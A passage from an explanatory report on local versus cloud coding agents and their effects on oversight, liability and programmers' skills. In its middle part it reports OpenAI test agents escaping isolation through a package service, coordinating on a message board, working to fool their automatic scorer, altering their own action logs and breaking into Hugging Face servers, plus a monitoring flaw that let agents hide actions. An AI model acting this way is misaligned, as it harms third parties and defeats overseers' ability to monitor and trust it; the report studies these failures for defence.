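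That encouragement may not extend to local models. The developers in the study mostly used Claude Code with the frontier models of the time. In the Pegatron comparison, an open-weight model far too large for any laptop needed far more repairs than Claude. Review that is adequate for a frontier model could therefore be too light for a local one. But a single local machine writes code more slowly, so its owner has a better chance of keeping up.

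A local user, like a company, can have a second AI review the agent's code. But if the reviewer is the same small model that wrote the code, it will probably miss many of the same mistakes. A user who also works alone has no colleague to ask and must rely mostly on tests and their own ability to read code, which may decline.

An employer keeps strong control over what gets merged, because it can require a second person to approve each change first. The company's code server enforces this rule, so it works the same way wherever the model ran. Amazon took a similar step after the Kiro outage and now requires peer review for access to production systems, according to Tech Trenches.

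### What a provider can see and stop

A cloud provider's filters check the agent's requests and the model's replies for misuse, even when the programmer is away. They can refuse a request, pass it to a less capable model as Fable 5's filter does, or flag the account for review. The provider can also correct a faulty model, close an account or suspend a model. Defenders of upstream control point out that none of these measures apply to a downloaded model, because requests to it never pass through the provider's servers.

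Even in the cloud, the provider has an incomplete view. Anthropic can follow a whole session in Claude Code because it makes the harness. When a customer connects another harness through the API, Anthropic says it can't reliably link the separate requests into a session. It also often can't tell whether an action is real or simulated, or whether a person checks the result later.

Filters also obstruct legitimate work. When Hugging Face investigated its intruders in July, it asked frontier models to analyse the commands from the attack. The providers' filters blocked the requests because they couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2 on its own servers, which also kept the stolen credentials in-house. It now advises other companies to have a capable model ready on their own equipment before an incident, but stresses that this isn't an argument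 against safety measures on hosted models.

### The provider's own agents

The intruders turned out to be OpenAI's agents. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the company was testing how well its models could find and exploit security flaws, with fewer safeguards than its public products have. OpenAI intended the agents to work separately and without internet access. But they could reach an internal service for downloading software packages, and they used it to post messages to each other and reach the internet.

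*OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged some 70,000 messages on the board and about 700 took part in the attack on Hugging Face. The agents already had answers to their test problems and were mostly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. They also put considerable effort into altering the logs of their own actions. These findings come from researchers at the evaluation group METR and at Redwood Research, who spent a total of six days at OpenAI's premises, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026).

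OpenAI had several chances to intervene. A team noticed an agent using the message board in late May. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert, and the on-call staff decided to let the test continue, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). In early July, a security team rebuilt the package service after it broke down, incidentally erasing the board, and the tests resumed. By 8 July, the agents had a new board. They broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July and ran their own code on 41 of its production servers.

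Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert on 19 July, and the company linked it to Hugging Face the next day.

This incident complicates the case for leaving control with providers. OpenAI had access to every request and the models' written reasoning, and could switch everything off, but the victim still noticed first. The people who saw the early signs didn't understand them, and those who led the response in July didn't know about all of them. However, the agents were in an internal test with reduced safeguards, so the incident doesn't show how well OpenAI supervises its customers.

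OpenAI's response is better evidence for central control. The company stopped the test runs, quarantined the weights of the model mainly responsible and delayed large training runs. In September, another research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access, and OpenAI paused training of its most capable models. *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that training resumed on 1 October with internet access barred. By then OpenAI was reviewing its models' past activity, and it has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised actions by its agents.

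Nobody could do the same for a model on thousands of private computers, because there would be no central copy to quarantine and no record to search for other victims. A laptop owner also gets no outside inspection like METR and Redwood's pilot review of OpenAI's internal systems, which found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from the company's monitoring. OpenAI says it has fixed the flaws affecting its production safeguards, though METR and Redwood haven't verified this.

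For now, the danger from any one laptop is much smaller. It can't run 1,200 agents at once with enormous amounts of computing power, and the models that fit on it are far less capable. OpenAI expects open models to reach comparable abilities soon, though it has an interest in presenting the problem as industry-wide.

OpenAI found that its agents in the incident rarely gave up, even on problems that looked impossible. No OpenAI model had solved 198 of the test's 898 problems, and those 198 made up 93% of the problems that agents discussed on the message board. A programmer who leaves an agent running overnight should therefore tell it that it may stop and report failure, and set a limit on steps in case it doesn't. A small local model given an impossible job is more likely to invent an answer than to break into a system, but the same precautions help.

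Hugging Face caught the attack without knowing which model was behind it. The owner of a server, database or cloud account can watch for strange behaviour and revoke access whether the agent's model runs in a data centre or on a local machine. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* recommends conventional precautions, such as isolating whatever executes code and monitoring credentials and the accounts that machines use. For an employer whose staff run local models, these precautions replace some of the monitoring a model provider would otherwise have done.

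### Who answers for the damage

Organisations that have suffered or caused such damage have usually blamed people or access rights. After the Kiro outage, Amazon concluded that somebody had misconfigured the access controls. In the Swedish television case, a newspaper's sources said an AI agent had deleted the season, but the broadcaster investigated and blamed "the human factor", according to Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release*. Both explanations suit a company that wants to keep using agents, but they may also be right, since somebody decided what the agent could access.

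Responsibility for the Hugging Face attack was unusually clear because OpenAI had built the models, started the agents and chosen the safeguards. The company publicly acknowledged its part on 21 July. Alabama's attorney general has since subpoenaed the company, and other states have asked it to preserve documents.

An ordinary overnight run with a cloud model involves more parties. If the agent deletes a customer database, the programmer gave it access, the employer allowed the practice, and the provider supplied the model and perhaps the harness. The customer can complain to the provider, but the provider may not pay. Claude apologised to Baude for its carelessness, but he got his notes back through Dropbox.

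The publisher of a local model bears little responsibility for damage the agent causes. The Apache 2.0 licence, which covers all eight models in the survey experiment, provides the software "as is" and excludes the publisher's liability except where the law requires otherwise. A court could still hold someone else responsible, such as the maker of a defective harness, but the user or the employer should expect to bear the loss.

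The Linux kernel project requires people to label AI-assisted contributions, and the Rust project has banned "vibe-coded" ones, according to Michels and colleagues. Both rules depend on contributors' honesty, especially when they use local models, because no provider then has a record that could show where the code came from.

An employer can ask for similar information in every pull request: who started the agent, which model and version it used, what it had access to, and who approved the result. Local users can state the version more exactly than most cloud users can, but it can be harder to say who approved the result. In the company that He and colleagues studied, nearly a third of pull requests had no human reviewer. If one of those changes did harm, the blame would fall on the developer who submitted it and the managers who had decided that nobody else needed to review it.

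## Whether programmers' skills decline less with a local model

Anyone who reviews an agent's work must be able to read code and find its faults. Faye and Osmani think that relying on agents erodes this ability. Local models are usually weaker and often slower than cloud models, so they might erode it less, but no published study appears to compare the skills of programmers who use local agents with those of programmers who use cloud agents.

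Existing experiments suggest that people learn less when an AI does the thinking for them, but almost as much as they would without it when they keep thinking while using it. Running the model on a laptop could affect how much people think, but only indirectly, by changing the price of another request, the quality of the model or the length of the wait.

### Losing a skill and never learning it

Skill atrophy is the loss of an ability a person once had. A programmer who could track down a memory leak alone, but can't after two years of giving such jobs to an agent, has lost a skill. A junior colleague who has always given that work to an agent never learned the skill. Both would fail the same test today, so a single test isn't enough to distinguish atrophy from never having learned.

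To detect atrophy, researchers have to test experienced people without AI, let them work with it for months and then test them again, preferably alongside a similar group that worked without it. Failure to learn is much easier to study, because researchers can give two groups something new to learn and test them the same afternoon. This is probably why most of the evidence is about failure to learn.

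### Learning a new library with and without AI

The best-known experiment is Shen and Tamkin's *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026). They recruited 52 programmers through a crowd-work platform and paid them $150 each. All used Python at least once a week and had tried AI coding tools, but none had used Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once. Over half had been coding for at least seven years.

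The participants had up to 35 minutes to write two programs, first a timer that printed every passing second while other functions ran, then a function that retrieved records and handled missing ones. Everyone had instructions and web search. A randomly chosen half also had a chat assistant based on GPT-4o, which had access to their code and could write complete solutions on request. Everyone then took a 27-point quiz on Trio without using AI. It covered concepts, debugging and reading code, but not writing it.

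The AI group scored 4.15 points lower on average, a statistically significant difference. The paper reports this as 17%, though 4.15 out of 27 is closer to 15%. *AI Coding Assistants May Hinder Skill Development* (divyavanmahajan, 2026) relays average scores of 50% with AI and 67% without from Anthropic's summary. The AI group wasn't significantly faster, although all its members finished both tasks and four of the 26 people without AI did not.

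The gap was widest on the debugging questions. People without AI ran into a median of three errors while coding, compared with one in the AI group, and more of their errors came from misusing Trio. Shen and Tamkin think that working through these errors taught the group without AI how the library behaves.

Shen and Tamkin also watched the screen recordings and sorted most of the AI group by how they had used the assistant:

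| Use of the assistant | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write code, then asked questions about the code | 2 | 24 min | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
| Had it write everything | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Began with questions, then handed over the coding | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
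| Repeatedly had it debug or check their code | 4 | 31 min | 24% |

The seven people who asked only about concepts did about as well as the group without AI. But participants chose their own way of working, and people curious enough to ask how the code works might have learned more anyway. The groups are also tiny, and the 86% comes from just two people.

Shen did this work as an Anthropic fellow and Tamkin works there, so the main result runs against the company's commercial interest. The result concerns failure to learn. Even the most experienced participants were new to Trio, and nobody lost an ability they already had.

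In *How does AI impact skill formation?*, Goedecke accepts that people learn less when they hand a task to a model, but he objects to some conclusions people draw from the paper. About half the AI group spent time retyping the assistant's code by hand, which didn't improve their scores. He says the AI users were 25% faster when those who mostly retyped are left out. He also points out that someone who learns only 75% as much from each task could still learn more overall by doing more tasks.

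A programmer who learns 75% as much from each task would have to do a third more tasks to learn the same amount overall. The four people who had the assistant write everything scored 39% on the quiz, against 67% for the people without AI. They would have had to work about 1.7 times as fast to make up the difference, but they were only about 1.2 times as fast. This assumes, crudely, that learning is proportional to the quiz score. Today's agents can save far more time than a GPT-4o chat window did, but they also leave the programmer less to do. Goedecke himself suspects that there's no substitute for working through a codebase by hand.

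### Understanding what an agent wrote

Shen and Tamkin expected agents to harm learning more than their chat assistant did. Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) tested something close to this in *(Im)Paired Programming*, giving 54 computer science students 50 minutes to build a web-based variant of tic-tac-toe. Half the students, chosen at random, used an agent that edited their files. The others had a chatbot that couldn't see their code and gave only short explanations or generic snippets of up to five lines, so they had to write or adapt the code themselves. Both tools ran on GPT-4.1.

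The students then answered 12 questions about their own code while seeing only a few short extracts of it. Those who had used the agent had built better games in less time, but they understood their code less well, by more than 0.8 standard deviations, which researchers usually call a large difference.

Next, all the students extended their games with only the restricted chatbot to help. Those who had used the agent did little better than the others, even though they started from better code. Among students whose first versions were equally good, those who had used the agent did worse.

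Balepur and colleagues also compared how the agent's users reviewed its edits:

| Way of reviewing edits | Students | Score on own code | Score on background quiz |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sent the next prompt, which accepted the edits | 6 | 62% | 60% |
| Rejected edits or changed them by hand | 15 | 66% | 68% |
| Accepted all the edits at once | 20 | 66% | 67% |
| Accepted the edits file by file | 7 | 78% | 71% |

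Some students appear in more than one row. Students who reviewed the code file by file understood the most, but they also knew more at the start and still scored below the chatbot group's average. Careful review may therefore provide only part of the understanding that comes from writing the code.

Students who code with AI also remember less of the code. In *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026), 29 students with AI scored 89% on a coding assessment and 26 without it scored 69%. Just after the session, 48% of the students with AI could accurately recall a line of the code, compared with 85% of those without it. In a later test, 41% of the AI group couldn't recall any line, compared with 4% of the others.

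Balepur and colleagues distinguish understanding one's own code from acquiring a general skill. Even an expert won't know what is in a file they have never read, so a programmer can lack that understanding without having lost any skill. Not understanding the code is still a serious weakness for programmers whose job is becoming what Vella and Blincoe call supervisory engineering work. An overnight run makes this worse because the programmer doesn't see the edits as they happen.

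### What competition records can and can't show

These experiments lasted a few hours at most. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (Yao, 2026) follows 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website for programming practice and contests, from 2018 to 2025. Nobody on the site enforces a ban on AI. Yao links some users to two contests that ban AI and supervise entrants in person, the International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC) and the International Olympiad in Informatics.

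Yao had no record of who used AI, so he looked for signs of it in how people practised. Someone who pastes in an AI's solution should solve more problems on the first attempt, make fewer attempts per problem and seldom resubmit in quick succession while debugging. Among users who never appeared on the rosters of the supervised contests, those who showed this pattern one standard deviation more strongly gained about 18 fewer rating points after ChatGPT's release, or roughly 6% of the average gain. The link was weaker and not statistically significant for users who did appear on the rosters.

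At the ICPC itself, by contrast, people who had started on Codeforces in the AI era were on slightly higher-scoring teams if their practice had shifted further toward the pattern. This association narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. Yao's explanation is that the qualifying rounds, which also ban AI, let through people who use AI to practise better and keep out those who use it to avoid practising.

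That may be right, but the data can't establish it. Programmers might solve more problems at the first attempt because they have improved or because they choose easier problems. The change in practice doesn't coincide closely with the release of either GitHub Copilot or ChatGPT. Codeforces contests are unsupervised, so AI may also have inflated some of the ratings that Yao uses to measure skill, and ICPC scores are for teams rather than individuals. Finally, gaining 18 fewer points means improving more slowly, not getting worse.

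### Missing tests of experienced programmers

Direct evidence of skill atrophy would have to come from people who were already good at programming, and no such evidence seems to exist. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) reviews research on deskilling and finds only usage data and self-reports for software engineering, with no causal evidence yet.

The available studies show that experienced programmers work differently with AI. In *Perceived Differences in Activity and Experience Between Developing Software With and Without AI* (2026), engineers reported that with AI they talked to colleagues less, reached deep focus less often and felt less in control of their code. More experienced engineers reported larger differences. *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control* (2025) observed 13 experienced developers and surveyed 99, and found that they keep control of their agents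 instead of accepting code without looking at it. Neither study tested what these programmers could still do without AI.

Programmers' own impressions of whether their skills have declined are much less reliable than a test. *Using Biometrics to Understand AI-Assisted Coding Performance and its Perception* (2026) describes a trial in which experienced open-source developers took 19% longer with AI tools but afterwards believed they had been 20% faster. People who misjudge their speed that badly could easily misjudge changes in their skills too.

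The nearest thing to a measurement of skill loss comes from medicine. After hospitals introduced AI assistance for colonoscopies, experienced doctors found precancerous growths in 22.4% of the procedures they did without it, down from 28.4%. But *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* lists serious objections. The study covered only 19 doctors, the patients treated before and after the introduction of AI differed in ways that affect detection, and other measures of the doctors' performance didn't significantly decline.

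Evidence from other professions gives some reason to doubt that experts lose much skill. Yao describes a three-month experiment with patent lawyers in which senior lawyers who had used AI later did better without it than a control group. Workers at a call centre who had been using an AI assistant were faster during its outages than before they had it. These people may have learned from watching the AI. A programmer might learn the same way by reading an agent's code, but could not by merging it unread.

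A proper test with programmers would be hard to run because researchers would have to enforce a ban on AI for months, and many people use AI even when told not to. In Shen and Tamkin's first pilot, 35% of the participants who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway. In the second, about a quarter did, despite stricter warnings.

### When one more request costs nothing

When help is cheap, people may ask for it before they have tried. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (Wu, Belem and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 124 adults solving logic puzzles. Each puzzle gave five clues to the order of six objects. Participants first solved some puzzles alone, then worked for 20 minutes with or without access to help, and finally solved more alone. The help came from a simulation that never made a mistake, and each request revealed the position of one object.

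Participants earned 15 cents for each puzzle they solved. One group paid 1.5 cents per request for help, another paid 2.7 cents, and a third had no help.

| Group | Average requests | Gain in correct objects per minute |
|---|---|---|
| No help | none | 1.95 |
| Help at 2.7 cents | 3.33 | 1.66 |
| Help at 1.5 cents | 6.67 | 1.32 |

The pattern fits the worry about free requests, but the evidence is weak. The difference in requests between the two prices, and the difference in gains between cheap help and none, were significant only at the 10% level in one-sided tests, which look for an effect only in the expected direction. Neither would be significant at that level in a two-sided test. One reason may be that people varied so much, since 33 of the 82 who could ask for help never did. The evidence is clearer that the cheap-help group ended up slower. In the final phase, all three groups were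 equally accurate, but this group took 112 seconds per puzzle, compared with 87 and 92 for the others.

The share of time people work alone before asking for help may matter more than how often they ask. In a further analysis, Wu and colleagues found that improvement was correlated with the former but found no link with the latter. Participants decided for themselves when to ask, so this doesn't show that time spent working alone affected improvement.

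Michels and colleagues describe open tools with open-weight models as having near-zero marginal cost, but a flat-rate subscription also makes each additional request free until the user reaches its limit. A subscriber who never reaches the limit would therefore see no change in the price of a request after moving to a local model. The price falls most for people who pay by the token. With a local agent, a subscriber who often reaches the limit, as Singh did, would no longer be forced to spend hours programming without help, and would lose that practice.

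Even they may not be affected by the price if someone else pays. Michels and colleagues report that three developers using about 100 agents at once ran up $1.3 million in OpenAI charges in 30 days and defended the spending as deliberate.

A visible price could also change how people write prompts. Yao cites research by Wang and Lee on 1.8 million prompts, in which users who could see what their use cost began guiding the model with detailed prompts instead of letting it search for a solution. In work by Balepur and colleagues, students understood their code best when they turned the requirements into technical instructions (74%), and less well when they copied the requirements into the prompt (65%). If a visible price encourages people to write technical instructions, removing it might reduce their understanding, though nobody has tested the effects of price on prompts and of prompts on understanding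 together.

Free requests could also help people learn. Wu's helper could only reveal part of the answer, whereas a language model can explain its code as often as the user likes. A programmer who isn't worried about the bill might ask more of the kinds of questions that were associated with high scores in Shen and Tamkin's experiment.

### Whether a weaker model makes people think

In June 2026, one developer reported on Hacker News, a discussion site for programmers, that using a local Qwen model required more thought. Singh likewise has to keep track of his project himself. These accounts are plausible, but neither includes a test of anyone's skill.

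Research outside programming gives some support to the idea that skills decline less with a local model. Yao summarises a study by Dell'Acqua in which recruiters with a high-quality AI tool disengaged, deferred to it and stopped improving. Yao also cites research in which physicians thought more critically when a system's output conflicted with their own assessment, and less deeply when it agreed. A model that is often visibly wrong would create more of these conflicts.

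However, people learn from errors only if they notice them, so they learn nothing from a silent error like Ministral's miscoding of incomes in the survey experiment. Yao also cites experiments in which both novice doctors and experienced radiologists misdiagnosed more cases after bad advice from an AI than with no advice. In others, people accepted an AI's suggestions with little scrutiny and became more confident even after it had erred.

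Errors that people notice can also lead them to delegate more. In Shen and Tamkin's experiment, the people who worked through errors alone learned a lot, while the four who kept asking the assistant to debug or check their code scored lowest. A weak local model gives its user more opportunities to do either. The developer at Pegatron recorded far more repairs with the open-weight model, but the count doesn't separate the developer's share of the diagnosis from the agent's.

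Some of the extra work has little to do with programming skill. Someone who spends an evening finding out why a runtime drops line breaks learns about runtimes, which helps with running local models but not with designing a database.

If weaker models do protect programmers' skills, the benefit will shrink as local models improve. Protecting skills would also be a strange reason to choose a weaker model, since a programmer who wants practice can do part of the job alone and use a better model for the rest.

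### What people do while they wait

A programmer could think about the problem while waiting for a response. In *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction* (2026), 140 people who had noticed a delay described their reactions. Only five said they had used the time productively, such as by planning the next query or rereading the instructions, and all five had faced a nine-second delay, the longest mentioned. Another 43 took the delay as a sign that the AI was thinking, which sometimes led them to expect a better answer. That expectation could make people check the answer less carefully.

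Delays can also discourage people from asking for help. *Worth the Wait?* (2026) found that users were less likely to keep asking questions after long waits. A slow local model saves money but takes more of the programmer's time. At $35 an hour, a 30-second wait uses 29 cents' worth of that time, about ten times the higher price of help in Wu's puzzles. A slow enough agent might therefore lead people to try solving problems themselves first.

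This works only if programmers wait for the agent instead of switching to other work, and agents make it hard to give other work full attention. *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave* (2026) studied people during short waits for an agent that might finish, stall or need an answer at any moment. Those who turned to other work kept part of their attention on the agent. In practice, users often run several agents at once, which divides their attention further.

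None of these three studies measured skill. They also involved short waits, whereas nobody waits for a job that runs all night. The faster local machines generate text about as quickly as some cloud services, so the delay may hardly differ.

Cheaper requests, weaker models and longer waits could have opposing effects on programmers' skills, so it is unclear whether using a local model would reduce or increase skill decline overall. A useful experiment would first vary price, accuracy and delay separately, with the same model and harness. Researchers could do this on a hosted service by slowing down replies or showing a usage meter, and could test programmers without AI beforehand and again several months later. If none of the three factors changed people's skills, there would be little reason to expect that running the model locally would.

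### Habits that keep the programmer practising

The best-supported habit is asking for explanations. Patterns in Shen and Tamkin's experiment support it, and *A Systematic Literature Review of the Use of GenAI Assistants* (2025) describes a test of Ivie, a tool that attaches short explanations to code the AI has just written. Programmers answered 90.2% of comprehension questions correctly with Ivie, against 65.0% with an ordinary chatbot in their editor. Many harnesses accept standing instructions, so a user can ask a local or cloud model for similar explanations, though a small model's may be wrong more often.

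Trying first and asking later has weaker support. It fits Wu's finding about time spent working alone, and Boykis does it. She also writes a first version herself and has the agent review it, which resembles a trial outside programming described in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026). In that trial, 968 people practised empathic communication while an AI evaluated and guided them, and they improved by almost a full standard deviation on most measures.

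The same paper describes a trial with about 1,000 high-school mathematics students. A plain GPT-4 tutor raised their scores on practice problems by 48% but lowered their scores on later exams taken without AI by 17%. Yao adds that a version that gave hints also improved practice scores without causing that loss. The tool's design can therefore matter a great deal, even when the underlying model is similar.

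There is a hint of this in programming too. *Using Biometrics to Understand AI-Assisted Coding Performance and its Perception* cites a study by Sankaranarayanan that compared people using unrestricted AI with people whose AI had scaffolding, meaning built-in support for their own thinking. Both groups were equally productive at first, but when they later had to maintain software without AI, 77% of the unrestricted group failed, compared with 39% of the scaffolded group. *Agents That Teach* (2026) proposes building teaching into coding agents so that developers don't accumulate "knowledge debt", its term for changes to a codebase that they don't fully understand. Anyone running an open-source harness can add such features, whether or not the model is local.

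Bastos and Ribeiro (2026), in *Verification-Conditioned Use*, interviewed 13 interns and junior developers in Brazil about how they avoid depending on AI. The interviewees mentioned reviewing code before accepting it, asking for explanations and practising without AI. Most often, they decided whether to use AI based on whether they could check the result. One said she uses it only for things she already knows how to do.

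That rule should help her keep learning, because she does new kinds of work herself. It does less to stop her existing skills from declining, because she no longer practises them. An experienced programmer may also need to do some familiar work by hand.

Faye recommends regular work without an agent, which is the most obvious way to limit atrophy, but nobody seems to have measured how much of it a programmer needs. Goedecke speculates that engineers may one day have to spend 20% of their time studying their codebases. Until there is better evidence, programmers can test themselves by fixing a comparable bug without the agent every few months and recording how long it takes and whether the fix passes its tests. Bugs vary in difficulty, so a few won't give a precise measurement, but the results would be more trustworthy than a programmer's feeling that they have kept up.
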